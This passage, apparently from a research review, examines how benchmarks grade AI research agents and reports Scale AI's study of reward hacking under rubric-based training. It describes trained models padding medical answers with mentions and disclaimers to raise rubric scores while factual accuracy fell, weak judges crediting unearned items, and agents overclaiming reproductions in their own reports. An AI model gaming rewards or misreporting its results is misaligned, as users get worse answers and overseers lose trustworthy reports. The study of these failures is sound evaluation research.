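A target can be much narrower than the claim behind it. One paper claims that its method improves the tuning of models that connect images and text. The target is the method's 79.42% accuracy on one set of satellite images, and the default tolerance accepts any result from about 75.4% to 83.4%. An agent that got 76% would succeed even if an older method would have reached 78% under the same conditions, which would mean no improvement. Some of the other 61 numbers, such as speedups, do include a comparison.

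When the target is to beat a baseline, the comparison is direct, but any margin is enough. A score of 41% against a baseline of 40% counts as success, even from a single run, although a gap that small could be due to chance.

### One verdict on the whole attempt

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 grades every attempt. It reads the code, logs and outputs, and treats the agent's report as unverified. It can write short scripts to recompute a result from saved files, but it doesn't rerun the experiment. It gives one score from 0 to 10, using fixed descriptions that Salunkhe and colleagues wrote before grading began.

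| Score | What the agent did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Ran the right experiment and met the target | Reproduced |
| 6–7 | Ran the right experiment but missed the target, or met it with an unresolved departure from the procedure | Partial |
| 2–5 | Made a weak, failed or off-target attempt and reported it honestly | Not reproduced |
| 1 | Left no evidence that any code ran, but made no false claims | Unverifiable |
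| 0 | Fabricated, copied or misrepresented the result | Disqualified |

The main difference from a weighted average is that working code can't make up for a missed target. An agent that implements the method perfectly and runs every experiment still scores at most 7 if its result is wrong. Even a correct number earns 0 if the judge can't trace it to an actual run.

The judge also has more room to catch faults that no item mentions, such as the unequal tuning in the earlier forecasting example. It sees the code and the results together, and it must check that the agent ran the baseline properly and didn't weaken it. If it finds a serious fault of this kind, the score drops to zero. This check requires interpretation, although it matters mainly for targets that include a comparison.

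Three people scored the 396 attempts that had started, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's F1 score was 0.82 against their verdicts on whether the agent had reproduced the result. PaperBench's judge scored 0.83 on individual items, so a broad verdict may be about as reliable as a narrow one, though the two figures come from different tasks. A wrong verdict also matters more in RECLAIM, because no other items on the same paper can offset it. Only one person scored each attempt, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed.

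### RECLAIM's results

Four agents attempted each paper once, and the judge confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 attempts.

| Agent | Mean score (0–10) | Papers reproduced, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.13 | 27 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5.00 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3.51 | 13 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.03 | 10 |

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so these rates don't show what the strongest agents can do.

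Success depended heavily on what the papers' authors had released. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers released with code, data and trained models, and 27% of those where it had to train the model itself. Where it also had to write the code, the best rate was 15%.

Because even this scale gives partial credit, the mean score and the number of reproduced claims can rank two agents in opposite orders. On the 34 papers with everything released, Muse Spark had a higher mean score than DeepSeek (5.47 against 5.29) but reproduced 9 papers to DeepSeek's 14. One attempt per paper isn't enough to settle which agent is better.

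In 63 attempts, the agent wrote all or part of the method but never checked it against any number in the paper, which was the most common failure in the agents' own process. A rubric with many items about code would probably give such attempts substantial credit. In another 76, the agent ran the right procedure but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions on the same machines, so they can't tell whether these 76 cases reflect agents' mistakes, chance variation, or errors in the papers.

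The agents' own reports of what they had reproduced were unreliable. Together, the agents claimed 128 reproductions. MiniMax claimed 43 and the judge confirmed 10, while DeepSeek claimed 19 and the judge confirmed 27.

### Comparisons from social science

The gap between completing the steps and reaching the right conclusion also appears outside machine learning and simulation. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 studies from the social and behavioral sciences. Human teams had already repeated each study with new data, and the original finding held up in 20 and failed in 19. The benchmark's 3,128 checkpoints cover every stage from reading the paper to deciding whether its finding holds.

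The ten Execution checkpoints for each study cover tasks such as setting up the software, running the code and documenting the output. The judge marks them without a reference answer. The 13 Interpretation checkpoints compare the agent's account of the results with the human team's report.

| Model | Execution score | Interpretation score | Correct conclusions, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 26 |
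| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 91.3 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 80.5 | 82.3 | 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.1 | 87.0 | 19 |

An agent that always answered "the finding holds" would be right 20 times. GPT-5-mini was right 19 times but scored 87 on Interpretation, so a high score on that stage can show little about whether the agent reached the right conclusion. Final conclusions make up only 39 of the 3,128 checkpoints, or 1.2%. These are older models and the sample is small, but the difference between execution and conclusions is large. Nguyen and colleagues warn that benchmarks that measure only successful execution may overestimate how useful an agent is.

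Agents can also do well when a benchmark gives no credit for intermediate steps. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original data and methods descriptions from 48 social-science papers, but not the results. The agents wrote their own code, and a program compared every number in their tables with the published one. For the three best agents, estimated effects had the same sign as the originals about 85 to 91% of the time. The best agent's estimates were within 1.96 standard errors of the originals, a common margin for statistical uncertainty, more than 80% of the time, based on the original standard errors.

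The conditions were favorable because human teams had already confirmed that all 48 papers were reproducible. Kohler and colleagues average the grades of all the numbers in a table, but only 36% of the table cells in their sample contain estimated effects. Many of the others contain standard errors or sample sizes, so a correct sample size can count as much as the effect that the paper's claim depends on.

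## Rubrics for long research reports: ResearcherBench, ResearchRubrics and DEER

In ResearcherBench, ResearchRubrics and DEER, an agent searches the web and writes a long report on an open question. The grader has only the text, whereas someone grading a replication can at least compare it with the paper's numbers. Much of a report's value lies in the quality of its argument, but interpretive items seem to be a minority in the three benchmarks' rubrics, partly because of what the designers asked of their rubric writers.

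### Instructions for writing an item

*ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) contains 65 questions about AI research, collected from laboratory discussions, interviews and online forums. One asks whether transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, could be redesigned to process video and audio as efficiently as text. A language model extracted the main insights from source material on each question, such as the original discussion and related papers. People trained in AI research then turned these insights into rubric items, and a second researcher reviewed each rubric.

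In the extraction step, the model had to find critical thinking, new hypotheses and "expert judgment supported by logical reasoning and evidence" for the 33 most open-ended questions. The guidelines for writing rubric items were much narrower. Each item had to be "easy to verify objectively", independent of the others, and something a judge could mark as present or absent. Writers also had to avoid subjective language and use verbs such as "explains", "describes" and "identifies".

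### What the instructions exclude

Suppose a report concludes that transformers can be redesigned in this way. Readers will want to know whether the evidence supports that conclusion, but an item that tests this would break several of the rules. It would be hard to verify objectively, because two competent readers can weigh the same evidence differently. Like the earlier item about the ablation, it would not be independent, because other items probably cover the studies and comparisons that the answer depends on. Finally, an argument can be partly convincing, so support for a conclusion is not simply present or absent.

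A rubric writer can still turn an expert's conclusion into an item, such as "identifies the volume of video data as the main obstacle". The expert has then made the judgment in advance, as in PaperBenchX, but these questions have no settled answer. A report that argues well for a different obstacle fails the item, and one that names the expected obstacle without any argument may pass.

The instructions to the judge have the same effect. The judge should answer yes if the report "clearly includes or adequately expresses the main content" of the item. The instructions don't require it to check whether the point is correct or follows from the evidence. Xu and colleagues accurately call the resulting score "coverage".

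The guidelines leave some room for reasoning. They tell writers to focus on essential concepts rather than specific examples, and the suggested verbs include "analyzes" and "compares". The keyword groups that Rao and Callison-Burch used when they regraded ResearcherBench show roughly what kinds of items resulted. About 74% of the 931 items fall under explanation, 40% under mention and 18% under critical analysis, with some items in several groups. Even the 18% may overstate how many items require interpretation, because a judge can often grade an item about discussing a method's limitations by finding the passage that discusses them.

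### How much the core findings weigh

Rubric writers gave each item a weight of 1, 2 or 3. Rao and Callison-Burch report how many verdicts they collected at each weight across three systems, so dividing each count by three gives the number of items at that weight.

| Weight | Meaning | Items | Share of items | Share of pooled weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nice to have | 330 | 35% | 20% |
| 2 | Supporting point | 474 | 51% | 57% |
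| 3 | Core finding | 127 | 14% | 23% |

Core findings account for 381 (3 × 127) of the total weight of 1,659, or 23.0%, compared with 13.6% if all items had equal weights. Weighting therefore helps, but the scale limits its effect because a core finding can never count for more than three minor details.

With the weights from all questions pooled, a report that missed every core finding and met everything else would score 77%. The best system in the original tests, OpenAI Deep Research, scored 70.3%. The 77% is approximate because core findings' share of the weight varies between questions and the benchmark averages the questions' scores. Items are labeled "core" because they are important, not because they require reasoning, so a core item can be as easy to look up as any other.

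ResearcherBench checks citations separately, and the results don't affect the coverage score. OpenAI's system had the highest coverage, but only 34% of the factual claims in its reports had a citation. Xu and colleagues suggest that valuable insights on frontier questions often come from synthesis that no single source contains. That may be true, but neither coverage nor the citation check tests whether the synthesis is sound.

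### ResearchRubrics and its six axes

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of requests, including business planning, history and consumer advice. The benchmark, led by the data company Scale AI, has 101 prompts and 2,593 items, all written by people. One expert drafted each rubric, a second reviewed it until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes.

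An illustration of this process shows an item becoming easier to check. The prompt is about whether social media has done society more good than harm. In the first draft, the item gives 1 point for covering different subjects, such as politics. The final version requires the report to identify at least five areas of society and is worth 5 points. The other two items in the illustration concern policy responses and sweeping statements without citations. None of the three is about whether the verdict on social media follows from the evidence, although a full rubric has at least 20 items and others may cover it.

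Each item belongs to one of six groups, which the benchmark calls axes. The last column of the table shows the average share of a task's failed items that came from each axis, for the three systems tested.

| Axis | What the items cover | Share of items | Share of a task's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit requirements | Points an informed reader would expect without asking | 39.4% | 49% |
| Explicit requirements | Points the prompt asks for | 27.7% | 26–29% |
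| Synthesis | Connections and conclusions across sources | 15.8% | 26–29% |
| Communication | Clarity, organization and tone | 7.8% | 17–20% |
| Instruction following | Format, exclusions and other constraints | 5.8% | 18–21% |
| References | Suitable citations that support the claims | 3.5% | 16–17% |

Of the six categories, synthesis is the closest to interpretation. For a summary of several studies, a synthesis item may require the report to identify overall trends and draw conclusions from the studies together. Implicit requirements are difficult mostly for the agent, though they sound interpretive too. An agent writing about a medical treatment has to realize that readers will want to know about side effects, while the judge only has to check whether the report mentions them. Sharma and colleagues write that each item "checks specific content presence rather than holistic impressions".

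The failure figures show each axis's share of failures, not the chance of failing an item. Each average leaves out tasks where the axis doesn't occur, so the figures for one system add up to more than 150%, and those for the less common axes look too large. Systems do seem to fail implicit items more often than the number of such items would suggest. Synthesis accounts for 15.8% of items and 26–29% of failures, but that gap may come largely from how the averages are calculated.

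### Mandatory items that the score treats as ordinary ones

ResearchRubrics weights items from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults. Items weighted 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory, and the rest are optional. According to the scale given to writers, a report that fails a positive mandatory item is fundamentally flawed.

The score doesn't enforce this, because it is a weighted average that doesn't require a report to pass any particular item. In a rubric with 26 positive items and an average weight of 3, failing an item of weight 5 lowers the score by 6.4 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps in the essentials or a sound report that lacks polish, so they also analyze failures on mandatory and optional items separately.

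ResearchRubrics doesn't report what share of the total weight each of its six axes has, and the shares can't be calculated from the item counts alone. If every synthesis item had a weight of 5 and every other item a weight of 1, synthesis would make up almost half the total weight. With the weights reversed, it would make up less than 4%. The released rubrics include the weights, so it should be possible to calculate the shares exactly.

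### Partial credit and pass-or-fail marks

In the 2025 tests, Gemini Deep Research scored highest at 67.7%, while OpenAI Deep Research scored 66.4% and Perplexity Deep Research 56.6%. The judge could mark an item as satisfied, partially satisfied (for half credit) or not satisfied. When Sharma and colleagues counted partial verdicts as failures, the scores fell to 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%.

A partial verdict earns half an item's weight, so the size of the drop implies that partial verdicts covered at least 12% of the weight for Gemini and 16% for Perplexity. Pass-or-fail marking is also more lenient about faults. A report that partly commits a fault of weight −4 loses 2 points on the three-level scale but none on the pass-or-fail scale.

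Nine experts marked the same reports, and the judges agreed with them more often when there were two possible verdicts instead of three. Agreement, measured as the average of the F1 scores for each verdict, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating the systems any better.

The systems ranked in the same order on the two-verdict and three-verdict scales. But some of the loss in agreement comes from having a third option. If all verdicts were equally common, random marking would score about 0.50 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three, so the judges would beat chance by a similar margin on both scales. That makes the case against partial credit weaker than it looks from the raw figures. This matters for interpretive items, because a report's reasoning is often partly sound.

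### Longer reports score somewhat higher

Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words, OpenAI's 6,300 and Perplexity's 1,800. Within each system's reports, longer ones tended to score higher for Gemini (correlation 0.28) and OpenAI (0.25), so length accounts for only 6 to 8% of the variation in their scores. The correlation for Perplexity was weaker and could be due to chance.

Sharma and colleagues think longer reports score higher mainly because they contain more of what the rubrics ask for. They also note that judges may favor length itself. They say only an experiment that varied length while keeping the information the same could separate the two explanations.

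The first explanation is still a concern if most items check whether a report includes particular content. An extra paragraph can satisfy another such item and rarely makes the report fail one it has already met, unless the paragraph contains a fault the rubric lists. But if an item judges the argument as a whole, an irrelevant or contradictory paragraph can lower the score by weakening the argument. Using the score as a training reward strengthens the incentive to add material.

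### DEER's coverage and quality items

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 101 items for all 50 of its tasks. A panel of experts wrote the items, drawing on 80 existing standards for reports and publications in 20 fields. Coverage items check whether the report contains a required component and addresses it fully. Quality items measure how well the report handles it. For limitations, a coverage item might check whether the report states them, and a quality item might measure how well the report explains their effect on the conclusions.

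The judge rates every item from 1 to 10, so an item no longer has to describe something that is either present or absent. The designers still wanted concrete, checkable items, but an item about quality leaves the judge to decide how good the work is.

A fixed rubric can't list what a report on a particular subject should contain, so an expert in the field wrote guidance for each task. The guidance consists of specific statements that the judge can check against the report. These statements resemble ResearcherBench's items, but a report earns no points directly for matching them. The judge uses them as background when rating the 101 items.

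DEER also moves most fact-checking from the rubric to a separate program, which extracts the report's claims and compares them with the cited web pages. The program can also trace some uncited claims to a source cited elsewhere in the report. In one example, a report cites a source for the efficiency of a new type of solar cell and later states, without a citation, that higher efficiency will reduce the land needed for solar farms. The program links the later claim to the earlier source and checks whether the source supports it. It does not check a claim if it finds no source for it anywhere in the report.

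### Whether precise items make judges agree

The main argument for ResearcherBench's instructions is that judges disagree about vague items, and a score that depends on the choice of judge is of little use. The evidence partly supports this. In the regrading by Rao and Callison-Burch, the two judges disagreed more often about critical analysis than about ResearcherBench's items overall (21.5%). In ResearchRubrics, after adjusting for the number of items on each axis, judges and experts differed slightly more on references and synthesis than on most other axes.

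Sharma and colleagues found that making items more specific with short examples also raised pass-or-fail agreement with experts, by one to three points. Having a language model expand the items to around 100 words lowered agreement by about 20 points. The experts probably marked against the original wording, so some of that drop would come from requirements the model added.

The demand for independence also has a good reason behind it, since overlapping items reward the same point several times.

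But ResearcherBench's scores still depended on the judge, even with these instructions. The two judges in the regrading gave the same OpenAI reports scores of 62.0% and 77.1%. In three-quarters of their disagreements across all systems, Gemini 3 Flash passed an item that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, so Gemini was more lenient overall. Even when an item is precise, the verdict depends on what counts as "adequately" expressing the point.

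The judges disagreed on 19% of the verdicts for both core items and supporting points, and on 26% of those for the least important items, so disagreement doesn't justify giving core findings so little weight either.

DEER tests this more directly. Han and colleagues had experts rate 45 reports and compared those ratings with ratings from five language models as they added the parts of the method one at a time. Krippendorff's alpha measures how much the five models agreed with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

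| What the judges received | Correlation with experts | Agreement among judges (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| A request for one overall rating | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions added | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Fine-grained items added | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Expert guidance added | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Splitting the dimensions into small items made almost no difference, and the models agreed less when using these items than when using no rubric. Agreement improved when the models received expert knowledge of the subject. That knowledge was written as concrete statements, so the result still supports being specific. It also shows that a benchmark can give judges specific facts without making each fact a scored item.

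### How much of each score is left for reasoning

None of the three benchmarks reports what share of its score depends on the soundness of the argument. The closest available figures are below.

| | ResearcherBench | ResearchRubrics | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks for each item | Pass or fail | Three levels, or pass or fail | 1 to 10 |
| Closest measure of reasoning | Critical-analysis items | Synthesis items | Analytical Soundness, one of seven dimensions |
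| Its share | 18% of items | 15.8% of items | 14.3% of the total weight |
| Separate check of sources | Yes, outside the rubric score | No | Yes, 28.6% of the total weight |

The shares are not strictly comparable, because two are based on item counts and one on weight. DEER's share follows from its published totals, which are plain averages of the seven dimensions, so format and ethics each count as much as Analytical Soundness.

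ResearcherBench leaves the least room for judging a report's argument, because its instructions exclude most such judgments before anyone assigns weights. ResearchRubrics allows partial credit, and its rubric writers can penalize faulty logic with a negative item if they foresee the fault. DEER leaves the most room within an item, because the judge can rate the quality of a report's reasoning with help from an expert's notes. But the weights limit how much that rating affects the total score.

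In DEER's results, Claude Opus 4.5's overall score rose from 5.67 to 6.41 with web search, even though its scores on all five dimensions of report quality fell. Analytical Soundness, for example, fell from 5.70 to 5.14. The whole gain came from the two dimensions that measure the use of sources, where a model without search does badly.

Different weights would not easily have reversed this result. If the other six dimensions were weighted equally, Analytical Soundness would have needed about 63% of the total weight for the version with search to score lower. The higher total is defensible because readers have good reason to value claims they can trace to a source. However, the decline in reasoning is visible only in the separate scores.

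## Training against a rubric: Scale AI's experiment on reward hacking

A rubric with a poor mix of items gives a misleading score. If developers use that score as a training reward, the mix also changes the work, because training makes a model more likely to do whatever raised its score. This method, called rubric-based reinforcement learning, can lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. In May 2026, researchers at Scale AI published an experiment showing this with medical and scientific questions. They also measured how much of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers simply for containing something.

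### The Rubrics as Rewards recipe

The experiment builds on an earlier method from the same company, described in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A language model wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. The model worked from a reference answer and gave each item one of four labels, which the researchers converted to weights.

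| Label | Weight |
|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 |
| Important | 0.7 |
| Optional | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | 0.9 |

A pitfall is a frequent or serious error. The rubrics phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the item's weight by avoiding the error. A judge marks each item pass or fail, and the reward is the weighted fraction of items met, as in any flat rubric. With these weights, meeting three Optional items earns as much as avoiding a Pitfall, and meeting one Important item and one Optional item makes up for missing an Essential one.

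Gunjal and colleagues also wanted the judge to be able to assess each item without outside context or specialist knowledge. That rules out most items about whether a claim is true, unless the item states the right answer.

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model answer each question several times, 16 in this case. It then compares the reward $R_j$ of each answer with the rewards of the whole group:

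$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_j$ more likely and those with a negative $A_j$ less likely. An item that all 16 answers pass, or all 16 fail, adds the same amount to every reward, so it cancels out of $A_j$. The rubric's weights therefore only partly determine what the model learns. A hard item that the model never meets has no influence, even if it is labeled Essential.

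The recipe worked well by the measures Gunjal and colleagues used. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with rubrics and another on a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. The rubric version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. It also scored up to 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test, which is graded without a rubric. The best results came from a variant where the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues found that adding up separate marks with fixed weights could be brittle.

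### Why rewarding measured work can harm the rest

Economists have studied a similar problem in pay. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed an employee who has two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. Let $t_1$ be the effort spent on the measured task, $t_2$ the effort spent on the other, and $\alpha$ the bonus for each unit of measured work. If the cost of effort depends only on the total, the employee chooses $t_1$ and $t_2$ to maximize

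$$\alpha t_1 - C(t_1 + t_2).$$

Moving effort from the second, unmeasured task to the first raises the employee's bonus without requiring more work, so the employee neglects the second task completely, however small the bonus. If that task is essential, the employer does better with a fixed salary and no bonus. A standard example is a school that pays teachers by test scores and gets less teaching of whatever the tests leave out.

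The result holds only if effort on one task comes at the expense of the other, the unmeasured task matters a great deal, and the employee is willing to do some work without a bonus. If practice at the measured task made the other one easier, a bonus could improve both.

These conditions hold only partly in training. A language model doesn't get tired, but an answer can't be both exhaustive and short, so completeness competes with conciseness. Completeness also competes with accuracy, though less directly, since each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. The model already writes reasonably accurate and concise answers before any rubric training, much as the salaried employee does some of both tasks. The argument can therefore be used to guess which qualities are at risk, but not how much they will decline.

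*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a later study of rubric rewards, adds that items differ in difficulty. In a weighted sum, correctly deciding whether a patient needs emergency care may earn no more points than reminding them to drink water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while the reminder takes almost none, so the model has a strong incentive during training to collect the easy points.

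### How Scale AI set up the experiment

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four separate runs. Two used 12,519 medical questions and two used 19,806 science questions. In each field, one run used a weak judge and the other a strong one, with all other settings the same. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection generated automatically from reference answers.

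Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, as the reference. They used the panel's grades only for evaluation, not for training. Before training, they compared each candidate judge's verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement with the panel, medicine | Agreement with the panel, science | Items wrongly passed, medicine | Items wrongly passed, science |
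|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The reward formula allows for negative weights. If $g_k$ is 1 when the judge finds that item *k* holds and 0 otherwise, then

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

The second sum gives credit for avoiding a fault, but it was always zero because every weight in the training data was positive. The rubrics could discourage faults only through positively weighted items such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria".

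### A weak judge gives credit that the answer hasn't earned

Mahmoud and colleagues separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. To measure the judge's errors, they checked the model's answers to 300 test questions every 25 training steps. They took the items that the judge had just begun to pass and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine under the weak judge.

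The 65% is a share of newly credited items, not of all the items the judge passed. Some of the increase in that share could occur even if the model found no new way to exploit the judge, because the judge's random mistakes make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. But the total reward from the weak judge kept rising after the panel's leveled off, so the amount of unearned credit also grew.

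HealthBench scores, graded by another model, showed the same pattern as the panel's scores. When trained with the weak judge, the medical model improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. When trained with the strong judge, it reached about 32% and stayed there.

The judge's mistakes also matter for items that ask for reasoning. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe and sort 53,447 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit. In 33% of them, the item had two requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. In another 17%, the answer made the main claim but left out the reason, contrast or qualification that the item required. So even when an item asks for a reason, the judge can reward the bare claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes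 was nearly the same.

### A strong judge can still reward worse answers

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for such gaps by comparing the medical model trained under the strong judge with the same model before training. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

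Both methods produced a winner on 432 of 500 questions. On 304 of those, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

The graders without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
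| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These graders had no rubric for the individual question, but their instructions favored short answers. A long list with several errors was supposed to score below a shorter answer with none. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, so an answer with one or two minor errors got a 5 and one with three or four errors got a 3.

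The average answer nearly tripled in length during training, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. If the share of false claims stays the same, a longer answer contains more of them and gets a lower rating. When an answer to a given question gained rubric credit during training, its number of false claims tended to rise (correlation 0.18), but the share of its claims that were false did not (−0.03). So the model probably made more false claims mostly because it made more claims. A patient reading the longer answer would still encounter more errors.

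The decline was smaller in other settings. In science, under the strong judge, the trained model still won 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric, and its overall rating fell by only 0.31. On HealthBench questions, the medical model's overall rating fell by 0.24, and graders without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the questions where both methods produced a winner. Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But those rubrics can't explain the ratings, because the model never trained on them and these graders never saw them.

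*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the medical test with a different model and different graders, again using rubrics from RubricHub. Two graders working without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, the first grader preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the second in 90%. In writing and dialogue, both preferred the trained model. The reversal in medicine therefore looks robust, but rubric training doesn't make answers worse in every field.

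### What the 12,956 items reward

To find a reason for the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify all 12,956 items in the rubrics for 500 questions as presence-based or absence-based. Presence-based items reward an answer for containing something. Absence-based items require the answer to avoid a fault, or require the judge to verify that the answer is correct.

| What the item asks for | Type | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
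|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of things | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Verified correctness | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoidance of something | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

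Presence-based items hold 90.2% of the weight and absence-based items 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. During training, the share of presence-based items that the model met rose by 14.9 percentage points, while the share of absence-based items it met fell by 2.0 points. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, which include negative weights, are less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

Safety disclaimers increased the most, from 26% to 60% of those requested. Yet graders without the rubric rated the answers slightly less safe than before. An answer can satisfy the disclaimer item by telling the reader to see a doctor, even if the rest of its advice is unsound.

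The low weight of absence-based items is only part of the problem. Using the changes above and ignoring the unclassified items, let *a* be the weight share of absence-based items. The trained model's advantage in rubric score is then

$$14.9\,(1-a) - 2.0\,a ,$$

which stays positive until *a* exceeds 88%. Almost no reweighting of the same items would have shown that these answers had become worse. The items on verified correctness even improved by 2.9 points, while the graders without a rubric lowered their ratings for factual correctness. Training with different weights would have produced different answers, so this calculation applies only to grading the answers the model actually gave.

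### Why errors are harder to list than facts

A rubric writer can turn each fact in a reference answer into an item. One item in the audit, for example, requires the response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. But reference answers don't list possible mistakes, and a response can get any fact wrong in many ways or add a false claim about something the reference answer never mentions.

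The rubric writer can cover all of these with one item, such as "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements". This item doesn't divide into parts the way a list of facts does, so it remains one item among many. The rubrics in the audit average 26 items, so with equal weights each item is worth 3.9% of the score. The first false claim lowers the score by that amount, and later ones don't lower it any further.

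A little probability shows how weak a deterrent this is. Suppose each claim has a chance *p* of being false, independently of the others, and the answer contains *n* claims. It passes the item on errors with probability $(1-p)^n$, and one more claim lowers that probability by

$$p\,(1-p)^n .$$

If *p* is 5% and the answer already has 20 claims, the reduction is 1.8 percentage points. With equal weights, adding another claim raises the expected score if that claim has more than a 1.8% chance of meeting some other item. This threshold falls as the answer gets longer, reaching 0.6% at 40 claims.

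### How much the mix of items explains

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their analysis of the items as correlational. They did not train a model on rubrics with more absence-based items, so the experiment doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. They also ran each configuration only once.

All of the graders are language models. In a separate test that compared them with medical and science experts, the panel members had F1 scores between 79 and 81, while GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The weak judge was only a few points behind the panel, but the test used answers from older models not trained against it. The gap could be wider for answers that exploit its mistakes.

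Each task was a single question with an answer of at most 2,000 tokens (word fragments). The models didn't have to run experiments or gather evidence, so these effects may be larger or smaller in agentic research.

The split between presence-based and absence-based items does not match the split between checkable and interpretive ones. An item that asks for clear, jargon-free language is presence-based but takes some judgment. HealthBench has an absence-based item that penalizes answers for listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal, which a judge can look up. Topic mentions, lists, specific statements and disclaimers together hold 79% of the weight. This total is a closer estimate of the checkable share, since a judge can settle most of those items by finding a passage.

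*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests more directly what such rubrics reward by making one kind of edit at a time to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing alone moves the reward by about one point, so the last two changes are too small to distinguish from noise.

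The study nevertheless attributes the reward hacking more to the weighted sum than to the items. The researchers kept every item's wording and changed only how the marks were combined. They then measured appropriateness, a score on separate HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward used in medical training | Appropriateness |
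|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with a limit on length | 27.1 |
| Same items in groups, with credit only if the whole group passes | 34.9 |
| Same items, with one overall score from the judge | 36.7 |

Grouping items makes isolated mentions lose most of their value and makes completing a group worth more. In a weighted sum, meeting an item with weight *w* always adds *w* to the score. If four such items are grouped, all four must pass to earn 4*w*. When each of the other three has a 50% chance of passing, meeting the fourth adds only half of *w* on average (4*w* × 0.5³). When each has a 90% chance, it adds 2.9*w*.

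This shows that the method of combining marks matters, and that shorter answers alone don't repair the damage. But grouping recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the single overall score recovered less than two-fifths. The rubric items may well account for part of the remaining loss. The two explanations are also connected, because a weighted sum lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy points, and a rubric made mostly of things to mention offers many easy points.

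### Rubrics that change during training

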